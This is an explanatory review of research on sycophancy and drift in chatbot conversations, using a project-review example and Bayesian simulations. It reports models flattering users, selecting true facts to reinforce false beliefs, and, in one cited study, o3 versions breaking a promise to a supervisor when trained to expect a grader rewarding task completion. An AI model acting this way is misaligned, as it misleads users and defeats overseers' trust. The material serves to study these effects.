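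The warm models nevertheless gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average across four sets of factual and medical questions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To test whether any change of style would increase errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on the knowledge test. A loss of knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain most of the new errors.

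If raters like warm answers, they could make a model more agreeable without preferring agreement. Earlier preference training may still have influenced the results, because all five models were finished chat models and GPT-4o wrote the warm examples. The experiment also does not show that warmth must bring agreement, since Isley and colleagues made comments more receptive while keeping nearly all their verdicts. The extra errors are false answers. Warmth might similarly affect which true facts a model selects, but the main experiments did not test this.

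In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated a different possibility, that models learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences.

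In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and was then given a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 0.7 to 4.2 during training. In related tests of programming style, results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

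This is good evidence that training can teach a model to follow the source of its rewards, but it is only indirect evidence about conversation. The tests involved programming and honesty, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on simpler rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. The direction of the tilt also depends on the grader. If a grader marks down one-sided summaries, a model that has learned to satisfy that grader would presumably write fewer of them, at least while it expects to be graded.

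### Agreement that came earlier

One objection to the approval view is that models show some sycophancy before preference training starts. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is trained towards high reward, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute. People often agree with one another in the writing used for pretraining, and the example replies in fine-tuning may add to the tendency.

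The reward formula multiplies probabilities that already exist, so it can strengthen an agreeable tendency but cannot create one from nothing. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but sycophancy remained, and some forms increased during reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier Claude model, however, two of the three forms they measured decreased. Preference training is therefore better understood as an influence that can strengthen or weaken the tilt than as its origin.

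### Why the tilt would grow

The other objection, more serious for an account of drift, is that a constant tilt in each answer does not by itself explain why answers become more slanted as a conversation goes on.

This view does explain some accumulation. If each of six replies independently has an 88% chance of leaning towards the user, all six will do so about 46% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a model that is equally likely to lean either way. The user can therefore collect many favourable remarks from a model whose tilt never changes. But the sixth reply would be no more slanted than the first, whereas in the project review the wording grew stronger, from a suggestion that the manager "may have played a part" to a summary that put his actions first.

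Defenders can answer that the tilt can vary within a conversation. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a request can be an entire dialogue in which the user's position emerges gradually. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 51% of the time when the user has only hinted at a view, and 55% once the view is clear. With β at 0.1, a model trained on those preferences would go from agreeing 60% of the time to 88% during the conversation, with no further training.

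Some evidence suggests that models respond to what they can infer about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But a previous conversation with a different user also raised it, so knowledge of this user's views cannot be the whole cause.

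Training may also fail to discourage the drift from growing over a conversation. A user who presses thumbs-up approves one reply and has no easy way to object to the combined effect of ten. In its first statement about GPT-4o, reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

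On this account, the tilt grows only if something changes during the conversation, such as the user stating their view more clearly or the model's own earlier replies adding to the context. A user who states a suspicion outright in the first message should therefore get most of the tilt in the first reply. If later replies become more slanted even though the user adds nothing, training for approval would not be enough to explain the increase.

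## The view that the model carries forward what the conversation already says

On this view, a chat model is fundamentally a program for continuing text, and it writes the reply most likely to come next in the conversation. Each reply is added to the text the model reads before writing the next one, so that text changes even if the user adds nothing new. Once the user and the model have both treated an account as settled, the most likely reply treats it as settled too.

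### Carrying on in the same vein

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, w₁ … wₙ, it calculates the probability of each possible next token,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ).

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A model can pick up a task from this text alone, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists three customer complaints, each followed by a category such as "delivery" or "billing", and ends with a fourth complaint, the model will usually supply a category without being retrained. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe this as the ability to "carry on in the same vein". Earlier rounds of a conversation can presumably serve as examples too. If a user has mentioned three incidents and each reply has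 connected the incident with the manager, the model has a pattern to follow when the user mentions a fourth.

The most likely continuation also depends on who seems to be writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text well requires a rough idea of its author's beliefs and aims. One of his examples is a text presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what a believer would write next, even though the belief is false and rare in its training data.

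Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten claims by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Although the encyclopedia contradicted itself, 64% of the articles the network then generated kept to one of the two sets, close to the share in the originals. When Andreas fixed the network's internal state at the average for one type of author, it produced that type's claims 89% of the time. He acknowledges that real models infer authors much less cleanly.

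### Why a conversation hardens

A similar inference could harden a suspicion. Suppose that after the team leader's first message, the model gives a weight of 20% to this being a conversation in which the manager's hostility is an established fact, and 80% to its being one in which that is an open question. In the first kind of conversation, a reply contains a phrase like "that fits the pattern" 60% of the time, and in the second kind 20%. Each appearance of such a phrase then triples the odds of the first kind. (All these numbers are invented.)

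| Replies so far with such a phrase | Odds that the hostility is established | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

The model wrote the phrases itself, so none of this is evidence about the manager.

This view alone doesn't explain why drift would favour the user on average. With these numbers, the phrase has a 28% chance of appearing in the next reply. The weight rises to 43% if it appears and falls to 11% if it doesn't, so the average over many conversations stays at 20%. A model that only continued text would drift towards the suspicion in some conversations and away from it in others. Something else has to bias the early replies towards the user's view, and training for approval could do that. If it raised the chance of the phrase to 60%, and the phrase's presence or absence still shifted the weight by the same amount,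 the average weight after one reply would be about 30%, and later replies would build on that.

### Playing a part

Shanahan and colleagues call the same process role-play. A chatbot's hidden opening instructions sketch a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model writes what such a character would plausibly write. The sketch is necessarily brief, and the conversation that follows extends or overwrites it, so a user can lead the model into a different role without meaning to. A team leader who confides in the model might gradually turn the assistant into a loyal colleague who shares his view of the manager.

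They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, rather than choosing an object and keeping to it. When the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names something that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

Similarly, the model in the project review could have given its replies without ever forming an opinion about the manager. When the user asks in round five whether his part was decisive, the answer only has to be consistent with the previous four replies. If the first reply were regenerated many times, some versions would probably include questions about the supplier, but few regenerated versions of the final summary would begin with the supplier.

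This account describes models before preference training, which gives commercial chatbots a more definite character. How firmly that character holds is an empirical question.

### One phrase in four forms

In the project review, the model first guesses that the manager's decision "may have played a part", then carries that guess into a restatement, a summary and a conclusion.

The model makes the restatement in round three, when it writes "That fits the pattern you describe." By then the context contains three incidents involving the manager and two replies that focus on him, and nobody has offered another explanation, so a sentence linking the incidents is a likely continuation.

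In round four, the model drafts the summary. The section on causes needs an order, and the conversation already favors putting the manager first because most of it is about the manager. People wonder aloud in conversation, but reports on failed projects tend to list causes, so a model that imitates such reports will be less likely to write "may have" than it was in round one.

The conclusion in round six is a shorter version of that draft, which already puts the manager's acts first. The original guess is still in the context, but so are several later versions without the hedge, and they look more like what the user has asked for.

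A tester could check this explanation by keeping all the user's messages, replacing the sentence about the pattern with a neutral one, and having the model write the remaining replies again. If the original sentence helped carry the suspicion forward, the final summary should change.

### Editing the model's earlier replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made edits of this kind to piecemeal conversations like those in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right answer, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed.

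The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. Some of the improvement is luck, because rerunning a conversation can change its outcome even without an edit. But in 40 conversations with one model, edited reruns still scored 0.085 higher than unedited ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's messages stayed fixed, so the difference must come from the model's own words and not from the user's reactions to them.

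This influence of a model's own earlier replies on its later ones is called *self-conditioning*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for mistakes that lead to further mistakes. In its experiments, the more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, beyond what the length of the text could explain. Larger models were just as susceptible. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, in experiments where they looked up numbers and added them. Such reasoning may not help the team leader much. A model can recalculate a sum from the original numbers, but if it reasons about why the project failed, it starts from a context that already describes a pattern.

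Shapira and colleagues showed that preference training hardly changes an answer that a model is already sure of. The model's own earlier replies, however, can sometimes change it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier wrong replies in the context, to see whether the problems they normally got right were also the ones they got right after the errors. For GPT-4.1, results after two earlier errors had almost no relation to its normal results (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking of problems). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so its surer answers mostly held up better.

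All of these tasks have right answers. The results show that a model's earlier words can change its later ones, which the explanation depends on, but they don't show that those words carry a user's suspicion forward.

### Two weeks in one conversation

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test with real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model. Each student had one continuous conversation, with 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models as context and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts.

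The conflicts came from a forum where readers had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. In one, a guest brings meat or dairy dishes to a vegan friend's dinner and asks whether that was wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. They compared replies written without context to replies written with the student's conversation, an unrelated synthetic conversation, or a short memory profile of the student as context. The table shows the change in percentage points, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

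| Model | Synthetic conversation | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |

An earlier version of the paper reported that the students' conversations raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 59% to 71% and GPT 4.1 Mini's from 89% to 91%. In the newer version, which uses a different model as judge, Claude's rise is only two points. Llama had the largest rise from a student's conversation, but that result is based on only 23 students' conversations. Ashia Wilson, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that sycophancy tended to go up but "didn't always increase".

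The result fits the carry-forward view only loosely. The ten conflicts had nothing to do with the students' conversations, so there was no shared account for the models to continue. They may instead have continued the manner of the assistant in the context, which did what people asked round after round. That would explain why synthetic conversations, which contained nothing about the student, had a similar effect on three models, but not why they made GPT 5.1 less agreeable. GPT 4.1 Mini had written all the replies in the students' conversations, so the other four models were given replies they had not written.

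A second test is closer to the case in which every sentence is true. Two of the models explained political topics, once with a student's conversation as context and once without, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. For example, when the survey asked what the government could do about election integrity, one reply proposed photo identification for voters and another proposed paper ballots. Both replies can describe a policy accurately, but they may please different voters.

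On average, the added context made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did when the model could tell what the student thought. The researchers asked each model to infer the student's politics from the conversation, and had the student grade the inference. When the student called it very accurate, the explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model had inferred nothing. The study did not assign students to reveal their politics, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is what the view predicts, because a model can carry forward a viewpoint only if the context contains it, as the team leader's first message contained his.

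### The part the model is playing

Memory profiles had the largest effects in the advice test, but the profiles came with instructions to use the person's traits in the reply. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of users without those instructions. The descriptions generally made replies more comforting and more hedged, but their effect on what the models would dispute depended on the situation.

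When users asked open questions about their lives, a description of the user made the models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem, often by pointing to the user's own traits. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the description didn't change how often the models held them responsible. In debates where the user disagreed with the model's position, a description made the model more open to the user's side. One model also took part in ten-round debates, where it abandoned its position significantly more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience.

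Kelley and Riedl suggest that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses them to get along. But the tests differed in more than the role, because only the debates gave the model a position to give up. The instructions may also explain part of the contrast with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles made three models more reluctant to find fault. In the project review, the model starts as an adviser and ends as a ghostwriter, a role that neither study tested.

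The part a model plays can also change during a conversation. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions, called persona vectors, in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the model's normal character to get a single direction. A model's position along this direction measures how close it is to its usual assistant self.

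They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near their usual character in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The largest departures tended to follow messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

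This supports the idea that training fixes a model's character only loosely, but it gives weaker support to the idea that shifts build on themselves. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but it poorly predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its earlier position, although that message itself grew out of the conversation. A team leader who expressed his distress might therefore see the model's character change, but the calm review of a project resembles the writing conversations, where little changed. The summary in round six could be skewed even while the model's character was still recognisably normal.

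### The case for carrying context forward

The obvious objection is that a model has to build on the conversation to be useful. If a user asks for references and then writes "the second one is not working", the model needs to see its own list. The editing experiment supports this objection, since 195 successes turned into failures. Removing earlier replies helped most when the task was to call the right software functions, but it hurt on programming tasks, where the model presumably needed the code it had already written.

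In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) shortened the context of real conversations in several ways. Answers became much worse when the model saw only the latest message, but only slightly worse when it saw all the user's messages and none of its own replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data by one method and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a setting that belonged to the old method. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. The researchers found this kind of harmful influence in about 14% of the replies they examined.

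The objection is right that a model must carry something forward, but the user's own messages seem to supply much of what it needs. In the project review, those messages contain the supplier's seven-week delay, the second warehouse and the words "I sometimes wonder". The model's replies added the pattern and the order of blame. Huang and colleagues also found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full. For an account like the team leader's, how well this worked would depend greatly on whether the summary kept the "may have".

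## The view that person and model mislead each other with true statements

On this view, the user's beliefs change along with the model's replies. The earlier explanations, in which training may make the replies more agreeable and those replies may build up in the context, don't require her beliefs to change. Here, she voices an opinion, the model answers with a fact that supports it, and she becomes surer. She then voices the opinion more often, which brings more supporting facts. This can happen even if every fact is true and she reasons well about each one.

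Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop to explain how some people become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. Their simulated user is an ideal reasoner who doesn't care about being flattered, so any false beliefs she forms must come from the evidence she receives or what she assumes about its source.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, the rule is

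odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the team leader in the project review thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that his manager wanted the project to fail. If a hostile manager is one and a half times as likely as a well-meaning one to miss three meetings, the absences should raise the odds to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

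In log-odds, a probability of 50% is 0, and independent pieces of evidence add up. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a belief by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, whatever the starting belief. An equally strong fact on the other side moves it back by the same amount, so one can follow a belief through a long conversation by counting such facts for and against it.

### A conversation with a factual sycophant

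The simulated conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0). The true answer is H = 1. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of data. Each independently favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
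3. The chatbot reports one piece of data to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

An impartial chatbot randomly picks which piece of data to report. A sycophantic one gives the reply that most strengthens the user's belief in the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the data. A factual sycophant does the same but can report only data it has received. Suppose today's two news items are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has said she is worried about vaccines, the factual sycophant mentions the allergic reaction and leaves out the study. If both items are reassuring, it has to give her one of them.

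The parameter π sets how often the chatbot replies sycophantically, and its other replies are impartial. A sycophantic reply supports whichever view the user voices, rather than pushing her toward a particular answer. In the basic version, the user is naive, meaning she assumes the chatbot is impartial, but her reasoning is otherwise perfect.

### The tipping point

The paper gives these settings but not the calculations that follow, which are for a naive user and a chatbot that is always sycophantic and always factual (π = 1).

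When she voices the false view, the chatbot can support it unless both pieces of data favour the truth. Both do so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 64% of the time she hears a true fact that supports the false view. With an impartial chatbot, the figure would be 40%.

She assumes that the chatbot picked the fact at random, so she gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which shifts her log-odds by 0.405. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in the falsehood, her log-odds must rise from 0 to ln 99, or about 4.60. Dividing 4.60 by 0.405 gives 11.3, so she has to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it. If she voiced the false view in every round, this difference would grow by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 facts per round on average, and she would need about 43 rounds.

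But she starts at 50%, so at first she voices the true view just as often. The chatbot can then support the truth unless both pieces of data favour the falsehood, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If b is her belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next fact favours it is

0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b.

This is more than one half only if b is above 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. On average, her log-odds move towards the truth below that point and towards the falsehood above it.

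At 50%, the formula gives 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. The sycophant does no harm on average in the first round, but the user can still pass the tipping point by chance. Two more facts for the falsehood than against it take her to 69%, and a lead of three takes her to 77%. The table shows how much these early facts matter. Its last two columns come from the standard formula for a random walk and assume that the conversation has no length limit.

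| Her belief in the falsehood | Chance that the sycophant's next fact favours it | Chance of ever reaching 99% with the factual sycophant | Same chance with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 45% | 27% | 1.2% |
| 69% | 49% | 42% | 1.7% |
| 77% | 53% | 57% | 2.6% |

A user who leans towards the truth benefits from the same mechanism. If she thinks the falsehood is only 30% likely, the next fact will favour it about 30% of the time, so she learns the truth faster than she would from an impartial chatbot.

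The 71% tipping point depends on π, the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. The general formula is 0.5 + 0.208/π. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%, which would put the tipping point at 92% for the lower rate and 80% for the higher. If π is below about 0.42, there is no tipping point, and only a run of bad luck can make the user sure of the falsehood. The measured rates come from medical and mathematical questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot selects facts to suit a user.

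The tipping point also depends on how she expresses her views. It would be 50% for a person who always states whichever view she finds more likely, because she would hear facts that support the falsehood 64% of the time as soon as her belief in it passed 50%. The hedge in "I sometimes wonder if he wanted it to fail" could therefore matter, but only if the chatbot treats a passing thought differently from a settled opinion.

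### Two simulated remedies

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Every user started with a 50% belief in the falsehood. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if that belief ever reached 99%.

They tested two remedies, making the chatbot factual and warning the user, both separately and together. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often the chatbot picks them that way (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about π and the question together.

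| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent data | Naive | More common at every π above 0, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| Factual | Naive | Less common than with invented data, but still above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 |
| Can invent data | Warned | Above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
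| Factual | Warned | Above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

They also simulated a chatbot that invents data at random, regardless of what the user has said. At every π above 0, it misled naive users less often than the sycophantic chatbot that invents data. Random errors can still mislead a user, but her new belief doesn't affect which errors come next, so there is no feedback loop.

Each remedy helped, but neither solved the problem, and a warned user was more vulnerable to the factual sycophant than to the one that could invent data. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing data. In their settings, if a warned user keeps voicing the same view, an impartial chatbot will support it 60% of the time if it is true, and a full-time factual sycophant will support it 64% of the time if it is false. Over 100 rounds, that is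 a difference of four facts, which is within the normal range of chance. A full-time inventor would support the user every time, and she would notice within a few rounds.

The user could tell an impartial chatbot from a factual sycophant by voicing the opposite view. An impartial chatbot that had been supporting a true view 60% of the time would support its opposite only 40% of the time, while the factual sycophant would support the opposite 84% of the time. But as she becomes surer of the false view, she voices the opposite less often, so she becomes less able to detect the problem as it gets worse.

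If she knew that π was 1, she could correct for it. She would give a supportive fact a likelihood ratio of only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31, for her view. She would give an unwelcome fact a ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, against it, because the chatbot reports one only when both pieces of data are unwelcome. With these weights, her log-odds would move towards the truth on average whichever view she voiced.

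Real users may not make the correction even when they have good reason to. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions Chandra and colleagues cite as examples, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

### Persuading someone who knows the strategy

Selected evidence can mislead even an ideal reasoner who knows how the selection works. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome.

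The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates, out of 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% in each of these 60 cases and convicts all 60. She convicts twice as many people as she believes to be guilty, although she fully understands the prosecutor's strategy.

The judge's average belief in guilt after seeing the evidence must still equal her belief before it. Here she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor cannot raise that average, but he can arrange the evidence so that more cases reach the level at which she convicts.

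The same rule limits how often a warned user can go badly wrong. If she understands the chatbot correctly, claims she holds with 99% confidence will be true at least 99 times for every time they are false. Starting from 50%, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. The naive user's rate in the earlier table, 15%, is far above that limit because she wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. So most of the danger in the basic simulation comes from that assumption, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million people among a billion users.

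The courtroom analogy is loose. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it, but the factual sycophant hides one of its two pieces of data in every round. The judge also knows which investigation took place, while the warned user has to estimate π from the replies. Finally, the prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the chatbot will support either view.

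### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result about a chatbot whose replies fit the user's own hypothesis. The user has seen initial data d₀ and holds each of any number of hypotheses h with degree of belief p(h | d₀). She picks one, h\*, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and reply with data from the real world, and over many replies she would come to favour the hypothesis that best predicts such data. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example d₁ from p(d | h\*), the distribution of data she would expect if h\* were true. She updates her beliefs as if the example had come from the world.

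To find her average belief in a hypothesis h afterwards, they average over every hypothesis she might have voiced and every example she might have received:

average = Σ over d₁ of [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / A] × B,

where

A = Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀), and
B = Σ over h\* of p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀).

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule. A is how likely she thought the example d₁ was before she saw it, and B is how likely the chatbot was to produce it. A and B are the same sum written with different letters, so they cancel. That leaves Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), which equals p(h | d₀) because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1. So her average belief is the same as it was before the chat, and the same argument applies to every later round.

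Individual beliefs can move towards certainty while the average belief stays the same. Suppose many café owners like the one in the paired-framing test start out thinking the menu and the roadworks are equally likely causes, and each example they hear favours the cause they voiced with probability 0.6. After one round, half of them are at 60% for the menu and half are at 40%. An owner at 60% then has a 52% chance of hearing another example that favours the menu, which would take her to 69%, and a 48% chance of going back to 50%. After two rounds, 26% of the owners are at 69%, 48% are at 50% and 26% are at 31%, so the average is still 50%. After enough rounds, nearly every owner is almost certain, half of them of the menu and half of the roadworks, whatever the real cause was.

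It follows that an owner's chance of becoming convinced of a cause equals the probability she gave it at the start. If she thought it 20% likely, she would become convinced of it in a fifth of such conversations, without learning anything about whether it was true.

In an experiment with a number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths also found that people grew surer without finding the answer. Their proof, however, concerns a chatbot whose examples contain no information about the truth. A factual sycophant has to choose from real data, so its users still get some information about it. As a result, 15% of naive users who start at 50% end up convinced of the falsehood with a factual sycophant, compared with half of those who use the chatbot in the proof.

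### Questions with more than two answers

The simulation by Chandra and colleagues has only two possible answers, so any evidence against one is evidence for the other. But a failed project can have several causes, so a fact about the supplier's delay does not show that the manager meant well. The proof by Batista and Griffiths allows more than two hypotheses, but raising the user's belief in one still lowers their total belief in the others, because these beliefs must add up to 1.

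Many decisions are also about amounts, and slanted advice can have quite a different effect on these. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans decisions such as how to divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat or after chatting with one of two bots. One bot was designed to resemble ordinary products, and the other was more sycophantic. Although 62% of the points the ordinary bot raised supported the participant's leaning, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. With the more sycophantic bot, the share of supportive points rose to 77%, and the gap between decisions was about the same as without a chat.

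If users were right half the time, a factual sycophant would support them at similar rates, 62% of the time at π = 0.5 and 74% at π = 1. On this rough comparison, the ordinary bot corresponds to a tipping point of about 92%, so a user with a moderate suspicion would still tend to move towards the truth.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a model in which the answer is a number. The chatbot has its own imperfect estimate of the answer, and shifts it by an amount β towards the user's leaning. Users expect a shift of β̄ and subtract it before combining the advice with their own estimate. The gap between two users with opposite leanings then changes by

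w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap],

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the advice. Suppose two colleagues put the manager's share of the blame for the project at 70% and 30%, and w is one half. If they subtract the right amount, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If they expect no slant and the chatbot adds 10 points in each direction, it shrinks only to 30. It grows only if the slant they fail to subtract is more than 20 points.

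On a yes-or-no question, the same fact shifts two people's beliefs the same distance in log-odds, so it doesn't bring them closer on that scale. But when they are estimating an amount, the same advice pulls both estimates towards the same number. The two-answer assumption therefore removes one way that even slanted advice can reduce disagreement.

The experiment also suggests that real users are less naive than the user in the basic simulation. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others, as they would if experience had taught them to discount the bot's slant, but frequent users may differ in other ways. The chats were short, at about three minutes and four or five bot messages each. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, five supportive facts in a row would raise a user's belief from 50% to only 88%. The experiment therefore tests only the start of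 a conversation and doesn't rule out a spiral that takes 43 rounds.

### How much each fact is worth

Shapira and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule determines how much a belief should change only if the starting confidence and the informativeness of the source are known. The simulated user knows that each piece of data favours the truth with probability 0.6. The team leader has no such figure for missed meetings or a request for a cost forecast. If neither fact bears on the manager's motive, a 20% suspicion should stay at 20%. If the team leader gives each fact a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the suspicion rises to 36%. Both facts are true and his arithmetic is correct, but he has overestimated how informative they are.

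A chatbot can encourage this mistake without selecting anything. The word "pattern" in the project review implies that three events have a common explanation, which makes each seem like stronger evidence than it would alone.

Every report in the simulation is also a new piece of data, but much of what real chatbots write restates what the user has said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, found a reflective summary in 36.3% of the chatbot messages it studied. A person might take a restatement as independent support, though an ideal reasoner would give it no weight. At the simulation's rate, someone who counted the same fact 12 times would go from 50% to 99% confidence.

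The project review also differs in who supplies the facts. The simulated chatbot has the data and the user learns from it, but the team leader supplies nearly all the facts himself. His chatbot influences which facts come up by asking about the manager and not about the supplier. The person can reinforce this, since people tend to test a hunch by looking for cases that would fit it, a habit Batista and Griffiths call a "positive test strategy". The team leader could know that his list is one-sided because the question was, but he would have to remember why he started listing the manager's actions.

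### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add genuine external evidence to a similar loop. If L is the log-odds that a user gives to the false view, and she has no natural bias towards either view, a simple case of their equation is

rate of change of L = aL − sinh L − E.

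The first term is the chatbot's feedback, which grows with her belief. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes her, multiplied by how much she likes flattery. The second term is her own tendency to return to an undecided state, and E is the steady push of good evidence towards the truth.

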